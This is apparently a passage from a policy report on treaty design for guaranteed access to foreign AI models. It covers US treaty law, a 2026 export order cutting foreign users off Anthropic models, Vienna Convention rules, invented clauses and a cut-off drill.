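The agreement has to specify when the holder of a deposit must pay it out. It also has to bind the officials who could order the service switched off, and they follow American law first.

### What binds a great power at home

International law makes little distinction between a treaty and an executive agreement, since both bind the state. American law distinguishes them by who approves them. A president can ratify a treaty only with the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can make an executive agreement alone or through a statute passed by ordinary majorities in Congress. A political memorandum creates no legal duty. The 2015 Iran deal was a political commitment, so President Trump could leave it without asking Congress.

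| Form | Who approves it | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political memorandum | The president | Any later president | The same day |
| Executive agreement by the president alone | The president | Any later president | After the notice period, or the same day if the president ignores it |
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | In practice the president alone | The same |
| Statute that carries out the promise | Both houses and the president | Congress, with a new law | Usually months or years, unless the statute allows waivers |

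A treaty is easier to leave than to join. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. Congress can try to prevent such exits, as it did in December 2023, when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It is uncertain whether the courts would uphold that law if a president defied it.

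American courts also apply a later statute over an earlier treaty, and they often cannot enforce a treaty until Congress passes a law to carry it out. The Commerce Department could therefore order a company to stop serving the example state while the treaty was still in force, and the company would have to obey. A statute would protect the state's access better than a Senate vote, and might be easier to get, given the obstacle that Hoffman sees in the Senate. The example state would do best with an agreement that Congress approves in a statute, with the access promise written into that statute.

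In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies and ends important treaties. Communist Party leaders control both that body and the ministries, so the legal form of a Chinese promise probably matters less. The example state would have to rely more on downloaded weights and collateral.

### The June 2026 order as a test

The order that cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an "is informed" letter. With such a letter, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and the requirement applies at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department had used these letters fairly often to control chip sales to particular buyers in China, but never so broadly.

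The letter cited a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review points out that the order covered all foreigners, not just users in those countries, and identified no military-intelligence use.

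The larger dispute is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might control. The weights are clearly technology, but they stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model. Some outputs, such as code for a cyberattack, could count as information needed to develop a controlled item. Access to the running model is the hardest to fit into the law, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, evidently because it doubted that existing law covered it.

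The government's best reply is that access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model by distillation, which arguably gives away some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review doubts this would succeed, because someone can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the finished software, yet the regulations do not treat sharing that software with a foreigner as exporting the source code. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

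No court is known to have settled the question. The government lifted the order a week after a customer sued over it (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Courts can also be slow. Anthropic sued in March over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge ruled in its favor only in late August (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The example state could not go five months without service while it waited for a ruling.

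On June 18, 2026, four U.S. House members from both parties also asked whether the department had skipped a required interagency and public notice process, what would make it lift the order, and who would decide. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the bureau told a House hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. In August, five U.S. senators asked the administration to explain what notice companies get, how they can submit technical evidence, and whether they can appeal.

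General rules can change just as suddenly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites a section of the 2018 act that lets the bureau change export rules without prior notice and comment. On November 19, 2026, the bureau published a rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American-owned buyers. The rule took effect that day, and the public could comment afterwards, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It gave data centers that were already serving Chinese-headquartered companies 90 days to get a licence, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers had no such period in June.

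The example state could ask Congress to enact a clause like this invented one:

"No agency may use any law to restrict the example state's access to a listed model, except in an emergency. An agency that restricts access in an emergency must give written reasons within 48 hours, restrict only the dangerous function or the users who misused it, and leave the previous model running. The restriction ends after 14 days unless a neutral panel extends it."

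The June order would have broken most of this clause. It covered all foreign users because of one reported bypass, gave no details of the concern and lasted 18 days, though Anthropic's older models kept running. The words "under any law" matter because the government has powers other than export control. Harvard Law Review notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, although it says sanctions law would have been an even weaker basis for the Fable order.

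Washington would object, with some reason, to letting an outside panel decide when a threat to American security is over. It might accept a weaker version that let it keep the restriction in place as long as it liked but counted every day after the fourteenth as lost service under the agreement. The president could still act in an emergency, and the example state would get its remedies.

### What the law of treaties provides

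If an agreement leaves out rules on breach and exit, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies them. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

**Material breach.** Under Article 60, if one side of a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without a legal basis or violates a provision essential to its purpose. If a treaty has many members, a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty only between itself and the state that broke it. If the example state had signed with twenty others besides the United States, it would probably still owe them the training ban after Washington cut it off.

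The default procedure is also slow. Except in cases of special urgency, a state that wants to end or suspend a treaty must notify the other parties and wait at least three months. If any of them objects, the parties must first seek a peaceful settlement. A state can lose its right to rely on a breach if it knew about the breach and carried on as if the treaty still applied, so a government that stayed silent for fear of angering Washington could weaken its own case.

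**Changed circumstances.** Article 62 allows a state to leave if there has been an unforeseen change in circumstances essential to its consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) reports that legal scholars disagree about whether the rule is valid and how it applies. The rule would help the example state very little. Everyone expects a state that stops training to fall further behind the frontier, so the widening gap would not be unforeseen. Finke suggests that the rule might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have.

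**Withdrawal.** Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, a state can leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. The state must also give at least 12 months' notice. States argue about which treaties qualify. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) reports that Sir Humphrey Waldock, a British lawyer who helped prepare the convention, thought states could normally leave treaties on trade and technical cooperation, but that disarmament treaties continued indefinitely.

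The drafters rejected this list as a fixed rule, but it shows a danger for the example state. If the access promise were in a technical cooperation agreement and the training ban in a separate treaty, Washington might be free to leave the first while the state remained bound by the second. Both promises should be in one treaty, because withdrawal normally applies to a whole treaty and Washington could not then drop access and keep the ban.

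A state that leaves without following a treaty's exit rules remains a member and may be in breach. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer 2010) explains that the state also stays responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect. These rules give the example state a legal claim but do not restore the service.

### Six clauses

The agreement under which the United States resumed nuclear trade with India is a useful model because it also covers the supply of something the supplier could withhold. Its text is in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007). The wording below is invented for the example state.

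1. Defined breach: "The United States is in breach if listed users lose the service for 24 hours, or if it scores below the agreed standard on three days in a row, whatever the reason."
2. Notice: "Either side may leave after 12 months' written notice. Full access continues until the last day. If a state suspends its notice, the 12 months start again."
3. Finding of fact: "A panel of three decides within 21 days whether the service stopped or fell below the standard. It does not consider motives. If either side fails to appoint a member or attend, an agreed outsider fills the seat and the panel continues."
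4. Automatic consequences: "On day 30 the holder pays the deposit to the example state, unless the panel has found that there was no breach."
5. Third-party guarantor: "If the service stops, the guarantor will provide its own best available model within 14 days, at a price fixed in the annex."
6. Right to resume: "Once the example state has lost 30 days of service in any 12 months, the training ban no longer binds it toward any signatory. The ban returns only after 12 months of uninterrupted service."

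An AI service is easier to test than many treaty duties. Inspectors could give the same 400 tasks to the state's service and to one sold to ordinary American customers. If the American service solved 80% and the state's solved 72%, a gap that large would arise by chance on fewer than one day in a hundred if the services were equally good. Daily testing would still produce one or two false alarms a year, so the clause requires three bad days in a row.

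The agreement with India sets deadlines for licences. If an official cannot decide on a licence within two months, the other government can ask for reasons. After a refusal or a delay of four months, that government can call urgent consultations, which must take place within 30 days. A similar rule would help with chip deliveries, though a hospital that had lost its model would need an answer in days.

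The same agreement requires a year's notice to end it, but either side may stop cooperating earlier if it decides that consultations cannot solve the problem. The notice period therefore gives much less protection than it appears to, so the example state's clause requires full access until the last day of the notice period.

If India is accused of breaking its inspection duties, its agreement with the United States treats a finding by the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency as a crucial factor. The agreement has no equivalent if the United States fails to supply India, and the two governments can only negotiate. The panel in the example state's clause would also judge the conduct of the state making the promise.

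A remedy can also require nothing more than talks. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, criticizes a later arrangement on reprocessing spent fuel. If the United States suspends its consent for more than six months, the two sides must "enter into consultations on compensation," but neither is obliged to pay. The example state's deposit would work more like the Iran deal's snapback, because the payment would go ahead unless the panel found no breach.

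The third-party guarantor here promises supply rather than military help. The United States agreed with India that if India's fuel supply stopped, the two governments would jointly convene friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom to restore it. But those countries did not sign the agreement, and the United States would have to help convene them. A guarantor for the example state should sign the treaty.

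It would also need chips that Washington could not restrict. The November 2026 rule applies to American chips in any data center in the world that provides a lot of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Washington could write a similar rule about data centers that serve the example state. Few countries have both a good model and chips beyond the reach of American rules, and China, the most obvious candidate, may be the one Washington wants to exclude.

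The agreement mentions "corrective measures that India may take" to keep its reactors running after a fuel cut-off, but does not define them. India's foreign minister told parliament that the agreement included a fuel reserve for the lifetime of the reactors, according to a Carnegie Endowment chart of official statements. American officials said the two governments had not discussed what the reserve's "reasonable operating requirements" were. The American law on the agreement (U.S. Government Publishing Office) says the reserve should match those undefined requirements. But some of India's own duties continue after the agreement ends, for as long as the nuclear material it covers remains in India.

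The example state's right to resume therefore takes effect after a set number of days of interruption, with separate interruptions added together. Otherwise Washington could cut off the service for 29 days, restore it for one and start again. The June order alone would not have released the state, but a second order lasting 12 days within the same year would have.

Washington and the other signatories might fear that a state tired of the ban would misuse a model to provoke a cut-off. The clause could exclude days of cut-off that the panel attributes to the state's own misuse. The signatories might also want to limit how large a model the state could train after its release from the ban. The state should resist a low limit, which would leave it free to resume training but unable to catch up.

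### Notice and the time to rebuild

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may leave three months after notifying the other members and the UN Security Council of the extraordinary events that have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed only the one remaining day. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate, and the United States regards North Korea as violating the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The example state's notice clause is written to prevent a state from suspending its notice and later resuming the count where it stopped.

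Finke surveys the exit rules of major arms control and environmental agreements, including the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate. Most deal with a state that wants to leave early, and none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once its purpose has been achieved. Finke also notes that in 2023 Russia announced it was suspending its participation in New START, START's successor, rather than withdrawing. A drafter should treat any suspension of access as a breach, so that the promisor cannot avoid the notice period by calling its exit a suspension.

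For an AI agreement, Finke recommends a five-year term, a new organization to work out when development could safely continue, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Most of the 86 agreements studied by two political scientists require longer notice, with four months at the 28th percentile. The notice period matches the fastest data center construction and is meant to let members stay ahead if an outsider starts building.

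That period is sensible for the United States or China, which would already have chips and engineers, but much too short for the example state. On the earlier estimate, the state would need 21 months to rebuild after two years without frontier training, even with suppliers' help. Suppose its reserve of downloaded models could keep its ministries running for nine months.

| Notice before access ends | Months without cover if rebuilding can start at notice | Months without cover if the ban lasts until exit |
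|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| 4 months | 8 | 12 |
| 12 months | 0 | 12 |

The middle column subtracts both the notice period and the nine-month reserve from the 21 months. The last column shows that a long notice period doesn't help the state rebuild if it has to obey the ban until the final day. The right to resume should therefore begin when the promisor gives notice. If Washington insists on four months' notice, the state should ask for a 17-month reserve or the money to buy one.

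*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) observes that longer notice also makes sudden exits less attractive. The Paris Agreement barred members from giving notice for the first three years and then required another year before they could leave. President Trump announced the American exit in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020, the day after the next presidential election, and the United States was out for 107 days. The exit rule gave voters a chance to change the policy before the withdrawal had much effect. But membership required little of Washington, because the agreement did not make its emissions target binding. With an access promise, a government could formally remain a member while the service was switched off.

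### A breach drill

The example state should rehearse a cut-off while the service still works. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), written for businesses after the June order but with advice a government could also follow, recommends finding every tool that calls the suspended model, directly or indirectly, including those that switch automatically to the newest version. It also recommends checking whether a substitute needs fresh validation before use. A hospital should do that work before a cut-off, since its approval to use one model may not cover another.

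Suppose Washington orders the service switched off without notice, after the state has listed its tools and tested its substitutes. The schedule below uses the six invented clauses.

| Time | Step | What the example state does |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1, first week | Detect | Confirms the cut-off with the company and moves hospitals and emergency services to stored models |
| Month 1 | Invoke | Files a complaint by the second day, appoints its panel member, and calls on the guarantor |
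| Month 2 | Draw on reserves | Receives the deposit, runs essential services on its own chips and pauses less urgent uses |
| Month 3 | Switch supplier | Moves ministries to the guarantor's model, one at a time, after checking the results |
| Months 2 to 10 | Resume | Rehires its core team, which the ban never prevented, and orders chips |
| Months 11 to 22 | Resume | Carries out practice runs, then decides whether full frontier training is still worth the cost |

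If Washington restores the service in week three, as it did in June, the state should stop spending its reserve but keep the complaint open so that the panel records the lost days. By month three, the state should have decided whether it wants a laboratory again or only a reliable supplier. A supplier would cost much less, and the guarantor's model may be good enough.

Ukraine last called for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum days before the 2022 invasion, but no meeting took place. The memorandum's consultation clause had no procedure for going ahead without one of the signatories. The panel in the example state's treaty can reach a finding even if the United States sends nobody.

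Iran's experience shows how the fourth step can fail. After the United States left the nuclear deal, France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a company, INSTEX, in 2019 to let European firms trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It handled a single transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. The three governments wanted to preserve the deal, but companies feared losing access to the American market. The example state should therefore ask its guarantor to carry real traffic every year, perhaps one ministry's traffic for a month, and should plan for the guarantor to be late.
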